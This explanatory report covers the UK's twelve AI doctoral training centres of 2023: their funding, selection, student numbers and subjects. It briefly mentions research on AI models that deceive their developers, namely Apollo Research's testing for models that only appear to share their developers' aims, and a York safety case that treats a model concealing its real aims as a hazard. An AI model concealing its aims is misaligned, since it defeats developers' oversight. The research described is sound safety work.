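# The twelve UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training announced before the 2023 Bletchley summit

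## What did the government announce on 31 October 2023?

On 31 October 2023 the UK government named twelve new university centres that would train PhD students in artificial intelligence (AI). Sixteen universities take part, and the government provided £117 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI policy, announced the centres and several smaller measures in a press release, *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package* (2023). The AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI, opened at Bletchley Park the next day.

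The money reaches the universities through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding in the UK. UKRI is made up of nine organisations. Seven are research councils, each covering a group of subjects, and the other two are Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports research in companies. UKRI published its own notice of the twelve centres on the eve of the summit and expected their first students in the 2024 to 2025 academic year.

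A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a university centre funded to admit a cohort of PhD students each year and train them together on one theme. An ordinary British PhD student works mainly with one or two supervisors, and the funding usually lasts three or three and a half years. CDT students take courses together, mostly at the beginning, then choose research projects within the centre's theme, and the doctorate normally takes four years. Outside partner organisations may contribute money, data, equipment or supervision, and many take students on placement.

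In 2018 UKRI committed £100 million to an earlier set of sixteen AI centres at fourteen universities. The centres opened in 2019, and UKRI expected them to train about 1,000 students over eight years. Companies and other partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million. Times Higher Education gave the period for the 1,000 students as "over five years". The two periods can both be right if the centres admit students in five successive years and the last cohort finishes in the eighth. Five intakes of 200 would also match the recommendation behind the scheme, which came from a review of the AI industry led by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and asked for 200 extra doctoral places a year.

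### What the £118 million contained

DSIT's package had five parts, and the department mentioned a sixth, the master's-level scholarships, as something on which the package built.

| Measure | What it offered | Money stated |
|---|---|---|
| Centres for Doctoral Training | Twelve centres for PhD students in AI | £117 million, already public |
| AI Futures Grants | Relocation costs for AI researchers and engineers moving to the UK | £1 million, new |
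| GREAT scholarships | Fifteen awards for international students of science and technology | None |
| Backing Invisible Geniuses | A pilot scholarship for school pupils who excel in international science Olympiads | A private donation of unstated size |
| Visa scheme | Internships and placements for AI researchers early in their careers | None |
| Master's-level scholarships | Places in AI and data science for disadvantaged groups | £8.1 million, already public and outside the total |

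The first two rows add up to the headline figure of £118 million, and the centres account for 99 per cent of it. On 31 October the UK government named the universities that would receive the centres' £117 million and the subjects it would fund. It described that money as "previously-announced", so only £1 million of the package was new. The trade body techUK nevertheless titled its response *New funding to develop skills needed for AI and health solutions announced* (2023), and Computer Weekly's *Government announces millions to fund AI skills* reported the full £118 million without mentioning that nearly all of it was already public.

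The fifteen scholarships for international students would have added little to the total. They are part of a programme that the British Council, the UK's cultural relations body, runs with the government's GREAT Britain marketing campaign. The British Council's *GREAT Scholarships* terms for 2024 set each award at a minimum of £10,000 towards the fees of a one-year master's course. The British Council and the campaign paid £5,000 of that and the university paid the rest, so the public share of fifteen awards was about £75,000. The awards may not have been new either. The 2024 programme already had twenty places in science and technology, universities had bid for them by 4 September, and the British Council planned to start advertising the programme abroad on 23 October, eight days before the press release. DSIT did not say whether its fifteen awards were among those twenty.

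By contrast, DSIT could have included the £8.1 million for scholarships in its headline figure, making it £126 million, but did not. This money goes to students through the Office for Students, the regulator of higher education in England, and brought spending on these scholarships since 2020 to £26 million. The £26 million had created more than 2,600 scholarships at 31 universities and colleges, at roughly £10,000 each.

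The press release also listed other AI measures from across government that week. DSIT named 64 NHS trusts that would share £21 million for software to help read chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to detect lung cancer. Oak National Academy, which publishes free lesson materials for schools, was to get up to £2 million to test AI tools for teachers. The Met Office, the national weather service, was starting a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute on forecasting. The list also included Airlock, a scheme for testing medical AI under a regulator's supervision, and a set of standards for AI in health.

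The order of the press release suggests what DSIT wanted reporters to notice. The first of three bullet points at the top is a promise to use AI to improve "every element of Britons' lives". The second covers the doctoral centres along with scholarships, visas and school-leavers' course choices, and the third covers lung cancer and teachers' workloads. The twelve centres are named only at the very end, in the notes to editors, but they received about five times as much money as the hospital and school measures, which together came to about £23 million.

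### What became of the smaller measures

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which made these promises, lost office in July 2024. The four smaller measures still went ahead in some form, though one was set up to last only one year and another now runs mainly on private money.

The AI Futures Grants opened first. According to the UK government's *AI Futures Grants* page, universities, research institutes and companies with fewer than 250 staff could apply between 19 February and 18 March 2024 for up to £100,000 each. The people they hired had to start work between April 2024 and March 2025, a period that included the change of government. The limit for each hire was £10,000, according to *AI Futures Grants scheme opens for applications*, a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, so the £1 million would pay for a hundred moves at the full rate. The grants covered visa fees, the surcharge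 that migrants pay towards the health service, travel, and the cost of giving up a home abroad. This addressed a complaint techUK had made on the day of the announcement. It welcomed the package but objected that the government had just raised immigration fees that were already well above those in neighbouring EU countries.

Sixteen organisations won, according to the UK government's *AI Futures Grants Partners* page. Six are universities and most of the others are small companies, in fields from clinical trials to charging points for electric cars. One winner, Apollo Research, works directly on the safety of advanced AI. It tests large models for deceptive behaviour, in particular for signs that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The amounts of two awards are on record. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield awarded prestigious government AI Futures grant* announces £70,000,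 enough for seven hires at the maximum per hire, and Imperial College London's *Professor Peter Pietzuch awarded the government AI Futures Grant* reports the maximum award of £100,000. There appears to be no public count of the people who moved and no trace of a second round, and the scheme seems to have ended after one year.

Later governments funded the same purpose on a different scale. UKRI's *Global Talent Fund* has £54 million from DSIT for about ten research organisations, in five-year grants that began in the 2025 to 2026 financial year. It pays for research as well as relocation. UKRI selected the organisations by formula, and none are small companies, which made up most of the AI Futures winners.

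The visa scheme lasted longer, but it changed before it opened. DSIT had promised a route for AI researchers. The resulting Future Technology Research and Innovation scheme also covers engineering biology, future telecoms, quantum technologies and semiconductors, according to the UK government's *Future Technology Research and Innovation visa scheme* page. The scheme was open by late 2024, when the law firm Capital Law gave 20 December as the last date for companies to register that year.

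The visa scheme works through the employer. A company registers with UKRI, which checks that it does research in one of the five technologies, holds a top-rated licence to sponsor skilled workers from abroad, and has at some point received a grant from Innovate UK. If UKRI endorses the company, it can obtain a further licence to sponsor temporary visas, and the researcher then applies to the government for the visa. According to UKRI's *Getting a temporary visa to do short term research in the UK*, the visa lasts up to two years for research and training or one year for work experience, the job must pay at least the minimum wage, and the post must be additional to the company's normal staff. The Innovate UK rule excludes young AI companies that have raised all their money from investors. The time limit also fits poorly with DSIT's stated aim in 2023 of encouraging people to build careers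 in Britain, since anyone who wants to stay beyond two years needs another visa.

The scheme survived the change of government and was still in the immigration rules in April 2026, according to Free Movement's *Immigration Rules Appendix Government Authorised Exchange Schemes* (2026). UKRI's *Future Technology Research and Innovation visa scheme* page describes it as open-ended. Take-up looks low for a scheme that began as a promise to AI researchers. In June 2026 UKRI's *Licensed sponsoring organisations for Temporary Work visa schemes* listed 39 names, but the list combines this scheme with an older one for research institutes and museums, and only about nine of the names look like companies. Three of those, Aegiq, Quantinuum and Quantum Motion, build quantum computers, and a fourth is the chip designer Arm. In August 2026 the immigration law firm BAL (2026) reported that the government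 planned to widen access for companies in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. It is unclear whether the wider rules are in force yet.

Backing Invisible Geniuses has grown the most, and the state has had the least to do with its growth. The Global Talent Lab, a research charity that studies how gifted people come to do science, leads it, and XTX Markets, a London trading firm, gave the founding donation. University of Cambridge's *New life-changing scholarships support talented Science Olympiad medallists to study at Cambridge* names DSIT as a partner at the launch. The scholarships are for undergraduates in mathematics, computer science and physics, so the first scholars will not be ready to start a doctorate until about 2027. Thirty scholars began in 2024 and 47 in 2025, more than four in five of them at Oxford or Cambridge, according to XTX Markets (2026). In April 2026 the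 firm promised a further $40 million, part of which will pay for fifty new scholars a year for three years.

The programme has since changed its name. *New scholarships launched for Olympiad medallists to study at Cambridge*, from St John's College, Cambridge, calls it Backing Ingenuity for Growth, which keeps the original initials. The charity behind it now operates as the Global Talent Fund, which is unrelated to UKRI's fund of the same name. A University of Edinburgh scholarship page still lists DSIT as a collaborator, but XTX's 2026 announcement does not mention the government. Some of the scholars now study in France, although the measure was intended to bring talent to Britain.

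The GREAT scholarships continued for at least two years after the announcement. The British Council's *GREAT Scholarships* terms for 2025, issued after the election, set aside sixteen places for science and technology, down from twenty, and listed AI and data science first among the eligible subjects. The British Council's *GREAT Scholarships for science and technology* page shows awards for the 2025 to 2026 academic year, offered in partnership with DSIT. The programme as a whole continues, with more than 150 awards for 2027 to 2028, but the British Council's current *GREAT Scholarships* page does not mention a science and technology strand, and there seems to be no notice that it closed. For home master's students, ministers have turned to a newer scheme, the Spärck AI scholarships. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT, cited up to 100 of these scholarships in a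 reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

DSIT, which ran the AI Futures Grants, no longer exists. Downing Street confirmed in July 2026 that there would be no separate science department, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, AI strategy moves to the Cabinet Office, while science joins business and trade in a new ministry that succeeds DSIT.

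## How were the centres chosen, and what did the £117 million buy?

DSIT named the twelve winning centres eleven months after the competition began. Shortly before the competition opened, UKRI announced that it would renew its AI centres and listed seven priority areas: science and research, health, environment and energy, sustainable agriculture and food, defence and security, creative industries, and responsible and trustworthy AI. Every bid had to address at least one, and could also address either of two optional themes, business productivity and public services. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, handled the bids on behalf of all seven councils.

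### Rules and timetable

UKRI opened the call on 29 November 2022, offering up to £117 million, and expected to fund 10 to 15 centres. Because it anticipated heavy demand, it limited each university to leading two outline bids, but let universities join any number as partners. First-round centres could apply again on the same terms as new applicants.

Each centre had to train at least 50 students in five yearly cohorts, unless it could justify fewer. It needed around 20 to 40 supervisors, a range that UKRI (2023) later told bidders to treat as a minimum. The grants run for eight and a half years, which allows six months for preparation, four years between the start of the first and fifth cohorts, and four years for the fifth to finish.

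Outline bids were due on 23 February 2023. A panel of academics, training managers and people from organisations that use research met on 25 and 26 April to judge them on fit to the call, management and pastoral care, and the training on offer. UKRI (2023) lists the 32 bids that went forward. The total number of outlines does not seem to be public, so the success rate at this stage is unclear.

Full bids were due on 13 July. Under the timetable UKRI (2023) showed to bidders, a panel would read them in the week of 4 September, and interviews would follow on 20 and 21 September. In the week between, UKRI told each team what the interviewers were likely to ask about. It did not collect the written reports from outside specialists that research councils often use. Five criteria carried equal weight: the students' training, the research environment, the centre's added value to the country, its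 research culture, and its management and resources. These concern how a centre is run more than any particular piece of research, which makes sense because most of the projects would not exist for a year or more.

The panels ranked the bids and then grouped them into bands of similar quality. Before deciding, UKRI compared the lists from the different interview panels and weighed the balance across the seven priority areas. A strong bid in a crowded area could therefore lose to a slightly weaker one elsewhere. Health was crowded, with seven of the 32 invited bids having titles about health or medicine. Two of those won. The other five may have ranked low, or UKRI may have limited the number of health centres to make room for other subjects. UKRI said it would publish the rank order but keep the assessments of losing bids confidential.

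Twelve of the 32 teams that had already passed one round of selection won funding. DSIT announced the result on 31 October.

### How often the government announced the money

The government had published the £117 million figure at least sixteen months before the centres were announced. It promised 1,000 new AI PhDs in the Spring Statement of 2022, and its *UK Digital Strategy*, published that summer, put the cost at £117 million and the first starts in the 2024 to 2025 academic year. UKRI offered the same sum in its call that November, subject to approval of a business case.

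The government announced the £117 million again on 6 March 2023, in a package to make Britain a "science and technology superpower". The UK government's *Plan to forge a better Britain through science and technology unveiled* describes it as existing funding, and the notes to editors identify it as the only money in the announcement that was not new. Later that year, the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* referred back to "the announcement in March" of the £117 million, implying that the funding dated from then. The October press release was at least the fifth time the government or UKRI had publicised the sum.

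The planned number of students changed more than the funding did. The plan was for 1,000 PhDs in 2022, but only "hundreds" by March 2023. UKRI required at least 50 students per centre, which guaranteed only 600 across the twelve. In December 2023 Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, returned to the figure of "a further 1,000 PhDs" in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Four months later Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state at DSIT, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the two rounds together would support up to 1,900 students. The first round accounts for about 1,000 of them, so the twelve new centres should train about 900.

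### What the grants pay for

A UKRI grant covers students' living allowances, their fees, their research and travel expenses, and the staff who run the centre. It does not cover supervisors' time, buildings and other overheads, or any equipment costing more than £10,000 per item. The equipment limit matters because AI research depends on powerful computers. One bidder asked how universities should meet the extra need for computing, and UKRI recommended existing facilities and said that computing provided by universities or partners would count as a contribution in kind. Up to 30 per cent of students can come from abroad, but UKRI pays only the home fee for them, so the university has to cover the difference or waive it.

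UKRI must pay at least half the cost of each student it supports. UKRI (2023) told teams preparing full bids, in written answers, that this minimum applies to the four years as a whole, so a company could pay for two years and UKRI for the other two. A centre can also take students whom partners or the university fund entirely. Outside funding is why the same grant can produce either 600 students or 900. Donelan (2024) stated in the letter that it would fund more than 300 students, who, added to the minimum of 600, make up the 900.

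The £117 million works out at £9.75 million a centre, or £195,000 a student if there are 600 students and £130,000 if there are 900. These sums include the centres' running costs and an allowance for inflation, which UKRI added after the universities had costed their bids at 2023 prices.

| | First round, 2018 | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI money | £100 million | £117 million |
| Centres | 16 | 12 |
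| Average per centre | £6.25 million | £9.75 million |
| Students expected | About 1,000 | 600 to about 900 |
| UKRI money per student | About £100,000 | £195,000 to £130,000 |
| From project partners | £78 million | £71 million |
| From universities | £23 million | About £39 million (inferred) |

The extra £17 million did not quite cover the rise in costs since 2018. The best guide to those costs is EPSRC's own doctoral centres, which pay for the same things. Chemistry World's *Doctoral training receives £1 billion but student numbers to fall by 5%* reports that total funding for those centres, from all sources, rose from £944 million in 2018 to £1.09 billion in 2024, while student numbers fell by 5 per cent. This means the cost per student rose by a little over a fifth, so UKRI would have needed just over £120 million to buy what £100 million bought in 2018. After allowing for higher costs,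 the 2023 round renewed the funding at slightly below its earlier level and put it into fewer, larger centres.

### £110 million or £71 million from partners?

UKRI uses the term "leverage" for the cash and in-kind support that others add to its grants. The Treasury expected significant leverage from the AI centres, though UKRI set no minimum for individual bids. UKRI told applicants that earlier doctoral centres had typically attracted leverage worth 20 to 40 per cent of the grant, and that the business case for the £117 million was based on those figures.

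The result was much higher, but the two official figures for it differ. UKRI announced £110 million in October 2023, while Donelan's letter of April 2024 gives £71 million.

The two figures probably count different contributors. UKRI's figure covered "all partners", and Camrose told parliament that the £110 million came from "industry, universities and other sources", whereas Donelan attributed the £71 million to project partners in business, the public sector and charities. If the universities supplied the difference, they put in £39 million. This is an inference, because neither UKRI nor DSIT seems to have published the split, but UKRI did divide the first round's leverage this way. Some partners may also have withdrawn or cut their pledges over the winter, or officials may have changed what they counted. UKRI's guidance was inconsistent even during the competition. The slides for bidders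 allowed universities to present their overheads as a contribution, while the written answers from the same webinar ruled them out as leverage.

If the inference is right, the universities' share rose by about 70 per cent between the rounds, while the partners' share fell even before adjusting for inflation. UKRI also expected each host university to underwrite what its partners had promised, so that a basic version of the centre could go ahead if a company failed to pay.

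### The dispute over PhD numbers

While UKRI was renewing the AI centres, EPSRC was planning to cut its own. On the day the AI call opened, EPSRC (2022) invited bids for up to £324 million to train PhD students across engineering and the physical sciences, down from the £441 million it spent in 2018. Times Higher Education's *Hundreds of science PhDs face axe as doctoral centres shuttered* (2023) reported that the number of EPSRC centres would drop from 75 to about 40, with some 1,750 fewer studentships over five years. The 2018 round had already reduced the number from 115. When researchers protested at that earlier cut, EPSRC defended it partly by pointing to UKRI's extra £100 million for AI centres, according to Physics World's *‘Dismay’ as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme*.

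The planned cut also affected AI, because UKRI's AI competition was for "the applications and implications" of AI. Bids on its mathematical and computational foundations that had no clear application to a priority area went to the EPSRC competition instead. There they had to compete with chemistry, energy and quantum computing for a budget that was expected to shrink.

University College London (UCL) did badly under this arrangement. It had two of the sixteen first-round centres, including one in foundational AI under David Barber, according to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*. In 2023 it had two of the 32 bids at the full stage, one on AI in healthcare and one on physical systems that produce large amounts of data. Neither won, and UCL is not a partner in any of the twelve new centres. The first-round centres took their last students in autumn 2023, so from 2024 UCL had no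 UKRI AI centre taking new students.

The complaint reached parliament on 6 February 2024, when Lord Hall of Birkenhead questioned Donelan at a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Hall told her that committee members had expected requests for money when they visited UCL Business, the company that commercialises the university's research, but had instead heard about "an alarming drop-off in the number of AI-related PhDs". He suspected that the way UKRI allocated its funding was the cause. Donelan replied that UKRI had changed its approach but that the number of PhD students would be maintained. Hall then asked whether UKRI was spreading its money thinly, or whether applicants in other subjects were adding AI to their proposals to attract funding. Donelan repeated that the total would be maintained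 and offered to have UKRI write with the details.

Five weeks later, EPSRC announced that an extra £135 million had allowed it to fund 65 centres, rather than the 40 or so its call had suggested. Even so, UKRI acknowledged in *£1 billion doctoral training investment announced* that they would train about 5 per cent fewer students than the 2018 centres, because costs had risen. Donelan's promise had therefore already failed if it covered all of EPSRC's centres, but if it covered only AI, her April letter to the committee is the evidence for it.

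In that letter Donelan counted five of the 65 EPSRC centres as AI centres, with £37 million from the government and £31 million from partners. She expected the seventeen centres, these five and the twelve from October, to recruit at least 230 students a year. She gave no earlier figure for comparison, but 230 looks like a rise of 15 per cent on the first round's intake of about 200 a year.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, however, because the 230 include students at EPSRC centres, while the 200 were all in UKRI's own AI centres. EPSRC was already funding related work before 2024, including a centre in robotics and autonomous systems in Edinburgh, and none of those students are in the 200. Without the EPSRC centres, 900 students in five cohorts is 180 a year, 10 per cent fewer than in the first round. Five more centres with ten students a year each would bring the total to 230,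 which is probably how DSIT arrived at that figure.

Donelan's figures make a national collapse in AI doctoral places look unlikely, though they are too imprecise to prove growth. They are a much weaker answer to UCL, because the national total could hold steady while a leading department lost its entire intake, which is close to what happened there. The letter also omits the subjects of the places. UKRI did not identify the five AI centres in its list of 65. A few titles suggest work on methods, such as the University of Edinburgh's centre in machine learning systems, but others combine AI with defence or net zero. UCL leads seven of the 65, in fields from quantum computing to drug development, and none has AI in its title. Hall's suspicion that money was moving from core AI research towards applications fits the AI call, which was explicitly for applied work.

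Donelan also pointed out that EPSRC funds about 1,000 other studentships a year through block grants that universities can spend as they choose, and that some of those students work on AI. She did not say how many, so her point does not settle the matter.

The argument continued under Labour in June 2025, when a peer asked the science minister, Lord Vallance, about a sharp fall in British students taking PhDs in computer science and AI. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), was more candid than Donelan's. He accepted that PhD funding through UKRI had fallen between 2018 and 2022, but said the overall number of PhD students had not, because the money now came from more varied sources. That number covers all subjects, so it does not show what happened in AI.

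### Doctoral funding since 2024

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026. UKRI has £1.6 billion to spend directly on AI over four years, more than on any other area, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The strategy commits UKRI to expanding the doctoral and fellowship routes it designs with businesses. The announcement does not give a number of places or mention a third competition for AI centres.

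It is too early to conclude much from that. The twelve centres should take their fifth and last cohort in autumn 2028. UKRI opened the 2023 competition nearly two years before the first students arrived. On the same schedule, a call for students starting in 2029 would open in late 2027.

UKRI is meanwhile funding foundational AI by another route. It is backing two new research laboratories as part of a £60 million commitment, and both will create opportunities for PhD students, according to SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*. The University of Oxford leads one, which will work on AI that keeps learning and adapts when circumstances change. UCL leads the other, which will look for alternatives to the methods behind most current AI systems, which need large amounts of data and computing power. The UCL laboratory's director is David Barber, who ran the foundational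 AI centre that UCL lost.

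## Which universities won, and what do their centres teach?

Eleven universities lead the twelve new centres, with the University of Edinburgh leading two. Seven of the eleven had not led a centre in the first round. Five more universities are partners only. The table omits the words "UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in", which begin each centre's full title.

| Main subject | Lead university | Partners | Title |
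|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Imperial College London | None | Digital Healthcare |
| Health | Edinburgh | None | Biomedical Innovation |
| Environment | Oxford | None | AI for the Environment (Intelligent Earth) |
| Environment | Southampton | None | AI for Sustainability |
| Farming and food | Lincoln | Aberdeen, Strathclyde, Queen's Belfast | Sustainable Understandable agri-food Systems Transformed by Artificial INtelligence (SUSTAIN) |
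| Media | Surrey | Royal Holloway | AI for Digital Media Inclusion |
| Scientific discovery | Manchester | Cambridge | Decision Making for Complex Systems |
| Robotics | Heriot-Watt | Edinburgh | Dependable and Deployable Artificial Intelligence for Robotics (D2AIR) |
| Language technology | Edinburgh | None | Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world NLP |
| Public involvement | Northumbria | None | Citizen-Centred Artificial Intelligence |
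| Practical AI | Bristol | None | Practice-Oriented Artificial Intelligence (PrO-AI) |
| Safety assurance | York | None | Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems (SAINTS) |

Universities in England lead nine of the twelve centres, and universities in Edinburgh lead the other three. Northern Ireland takes part through Queen's University Belfast. No Welsh university takes part, although Swansea University led a first-round centre and UKRI invited it to submit a full bid for another, with partners in Aberystwyth, Bangor, Bristol and Cardiff. London universities led five of the sixteen first-round centres but lead only one of the twelve, at Imperial.

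Defence and security is the only priority area that is not the main subject of any centre. None of the 32 bids that UKRI invited in May 2023 had defence in its title, so the subject was already missing before the final selection.

Some of the titles give little idea of the work. Students at the Manchester and Cambridge centre develop AI methods to speed up discoveries in astronomy, engineering biology and materials science, according to the University of Manchester's *University to train next generation of AI researchers*. Bristol's students also work on scientific problems, but the University of Bristol emphasises managing an AI application throughout its life, including measuring its carbon footprint. Surrey's centre aims to make digital media usable by people of any age or background and by people with disabilities. Lincoln's bid covered weeding, livestock monitoring and food supply chains.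 Under the bid, each student would have two supervisors from different universities and a carbon budget for the research.

DSIT promised that every student at the twelve centres would learn about responsible, trustworthy and safe AI. This is the main subject of research at York and at two of the centres in Edinburgh.

### Safety assurance at York

York's centre, SAINTS, now calls itself the centre in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems rather than using the title in the table. It belongs to safety assurance, an older engineering field whose practitioners try to establish whether a system is safe enough for a stated use and to justify that judgement to others. Their main product is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Makers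 of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted them.

To prepare a safety case, engineers first describe the system and the setting where people will use it. They then list the hazards, meaning the possible sources of harm, and estimate the risk of each from the likelihood and severity of the harm. They remove the hazards they can and try to make harm from the rest less likely or less severe, for example by changing the design or restricting who may use the system. Some risk always remains, and a named person or organisation has to decide whether to accept it. The usual British test is that the risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner of the risk to stop when the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

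The safety case sets out the result so that a regulator or another engineer can challenge it. Its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe in its setting. Narrower claims, usually about how the engineers have controlled each hazard, support the main claim, and test results and other data support the narrower ones. A badly made safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already taken, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

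The word "lifelong" in the original title refers to the difficulty of assuring a system's safety for as long as it is in use, which AI makes worse. A developer may retrain an AI system after release, or the system may keep learning in use, so evidence about the tested version may not hold for the version in service a year later. The setting changes too. York's bid used the example of cancer screening, where a system has to adapt to new medical knowledge and regional differences in practice without endangering patients or serving some social groups worse than others. Users also come to rely on a system more as they get used to it. A driver may supervise a car less closely over time, though the original safety case may have assumed close supervision.

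When SAINTS won its funding, its director, Ibrahim Habli, argued that Britain did not need to "reinvent the wheel" because methods for dealing with safety already existed (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*). The 2026 paper he co-authored is more guarded. It acknowledges that many of the field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that mathematical proof of correctness has been hard to apply even to much simpler software.

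SAINTS takes students from computer science, engineering, mathematics, economics, health sciences, law, philosophy and sociology. Those who cannot program well enough attend a "bootcamp" before the first term, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Applicants do not need a supervisor or a research proposal at the first stage, and the academics who read the applications do not see applicants' names. The later stage includes a group discussion where staff watch how candidates work with others. Colin Paterson, who designs the training, says in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that the taught modules are meant to get students from different subjects to "speak the same language".

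More than thirty outside organisations support the centre, and students spend part of the doctorate working with one. A typical partner is NATS, the air traffic control company, which handles about 2.5 million flights a year. NATS wants to give its controllers AI tools, but it must first show that the tools are safe, and it needs people who know how to do that.

### Three SAINTS projects

Shaun Feakins works on safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. His 2026 paper with Habli and Phillip Morgan, who leads the centre's law teaching, criticises how AI researchers have borrowed the idea. In their view, most researchers wait until a model is finished, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. The three contrast this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design,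 and test flights provide only part of the evidence.

The paper includes a worked example whose top claim is that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazards: a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and one that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument requires evidence from the model's development, its release and the period afterwards. The evidence comes from other researchers' published work on various models, so the example shows the form of a safety case without establishing that any real model is safe.

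Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the usual calculation of risk would no longer work, because the harm would be in effect infinite. Their suggestion that the "reasonably practicable" test eases this problem seems less convincing than the rest of the paper, because the test weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents, and no burden is out of proportion to an infinite harm.

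Poppy Fynes of SAINTS co-wrote *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a paper on driverless trains, with four others. Unlike driverless metros, which run on closed tracks, a driverless main-line train has to recognise signals and stations in the open. Drivers in Britain need to see a signal four to eight seconds before they pass it, which is 220 to 440 metres at 125 miles an hour. In the paper's tests, an image-recognition model trained on a public railway dataset failed to detect British signals 400 metres away.

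Because a railway line hardly changes, they propose using landmarks on the route, such as the edge of a platform, to determine when the system should switch from cruising to approaching a station. Different measurements matter after the switch. They tested part of this idea in a simulator, on 25 runs of a line into Newcastle. An experienced railway professional decided how much weight each measurement should have in each phase of the journey. The researchers then compared predictions of the next use of the power or brake controls with those of a standard method that weights all measurements equally. While the train was cruising, accuracy rose from between 65 and 75 per cent to about 80 per cent, and to about 90 per cent when the system also used earlier control inputs. Across most phases the gain was nearer 5 per cent.

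These results come from one route, and the researchers adjusted the weights until they worked well there. The best version also depends on a perfect memory of what the train has just done, which the researchers have had trouble reproducing outside the simulator. The work is an early step towards a safety argument for driverless main-line trains, and is still far from producing a train that could run without a driver.

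The third project starts from social research. Prenika Anand, who joined in the first cohort, had studied whether digital technology prevents loneliness among older people. She came to York to work on AI and ageism, as she explains in the University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024). In December 2025 she presented an episode of the centre's podcast, listed by Audible, on whether assistive technology makes carers and the people they look after feel safe. An engineer working alone might well leave that kind of harm off a list of hazards.

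### Language and robots in Edinburgh

Edinburgh's language centre studies what happens after the release of software such as ChatGPT, when people use it in ways its makers did not foresee. This includes biased training data, the loss of human control over decisions, and the legal and design questions that follow. Students learn the technical side of language models, and the director, John Vines, also wants them to involve the public in designing new applications from the start. He said in the University of Edinburgh's *UKRI announces funding for three new CDTs in artificial intelligence* (2023) that developers had so far deployed AI on the public instead of designing it with them.

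The language centre's bid listed DeepMind, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among its partners, alongside the BBC and the Scottish government. Partners set problems for groups of students and take individuals as interns. Students see how the companies work, but their training is partly shaped by some of the firms whose products they may need to criticise.

Heriot-Watt's robotics centre, D2AIR, has a more practical aim. Its first theme was trustworthy AI and its second was increasing business productivity, so it has to produce robots that are safe and that companies want to use. Its founders argued that many of the AI methods now in robots were not designed with safety in mind, which matters more when a machine can move around a kitchen or a building site. Students can test their work at the National Robotarium, a research facility on campus with living quarters for trials of robots that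 help people at home, and mock-ups of farmland and the moon's surface. The bid listed more than 80 partners.

### Which first-round centres continued?

Four of the sixteen first-round centres have a clear successor in the 2023 round. Comparing UKRI's list of those centres with its later list of invited bids gives some idea of what happened to the rest.

| Position after the 2023 round | First-round centres |
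|---|---|
| Successor among the twelve | Bristol (interactive AI), Edinburgh (biomedical AI), Edinburgh (language), Imperial (healthcare) |
| Related bid invited in May 2023, but no centre among the twelve | Exeter (environment), King's (safe and trusted AI), Leeds (medical diagnosis), Queen Mary (music), Swansea (advanced computing), UCL (healthcare) |
| No clearly related bid on the May list | Bath (responsible AI), Cambridge (environmental risks), Glasgow (socially intelligent agents), Sheffield (speech and language), Southampton (electronic devices), UCL (foundational AI) |

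Southampton and Cambridge are in the new round, but with different subjects. The table doesn't show that Heriot-Watt's centre follows two robotics centres that EPSRC funded at the same site.

Experience of running an AI centre seems to have helped little at the last stage. Ten of the 32 invited bids were to continue a first-round centre, and four of them won (40 per cent), compared with eight of the other 22 (36 per cent). With so few bids, the difference is too small to suggest an advantage, which is consistent with UKRI's rule that old and new applicants should compete on the same terms.

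The centres that continued moved towards applications, as the call required. Peter Flach, who directed Bristol's centre in interactive AI and now leads its successor, described this as a natural step as the technology matured. Edinburgh's earlier centre trained students in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Its head, Mirella Lapata, helped bid for the new centre, which adds design and law.

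### Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial

King's College London and Imperial ran the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, the first-round centre with the most obvious connection to safety. It taught students to use symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules instead of having a program learn patterns from data. Engineers can check such a model and sometimes prove that it will behave correctly, and users can follow its reasoning. The centre's *PhD programme* also included philosophy, ethics and a group project with companies.

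The centre took 11 students in its second year (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020) and announced a fifth cohort of 20 on 6 October 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). The government named the twelve new centres on 31 October, and King's was not among their host universities.

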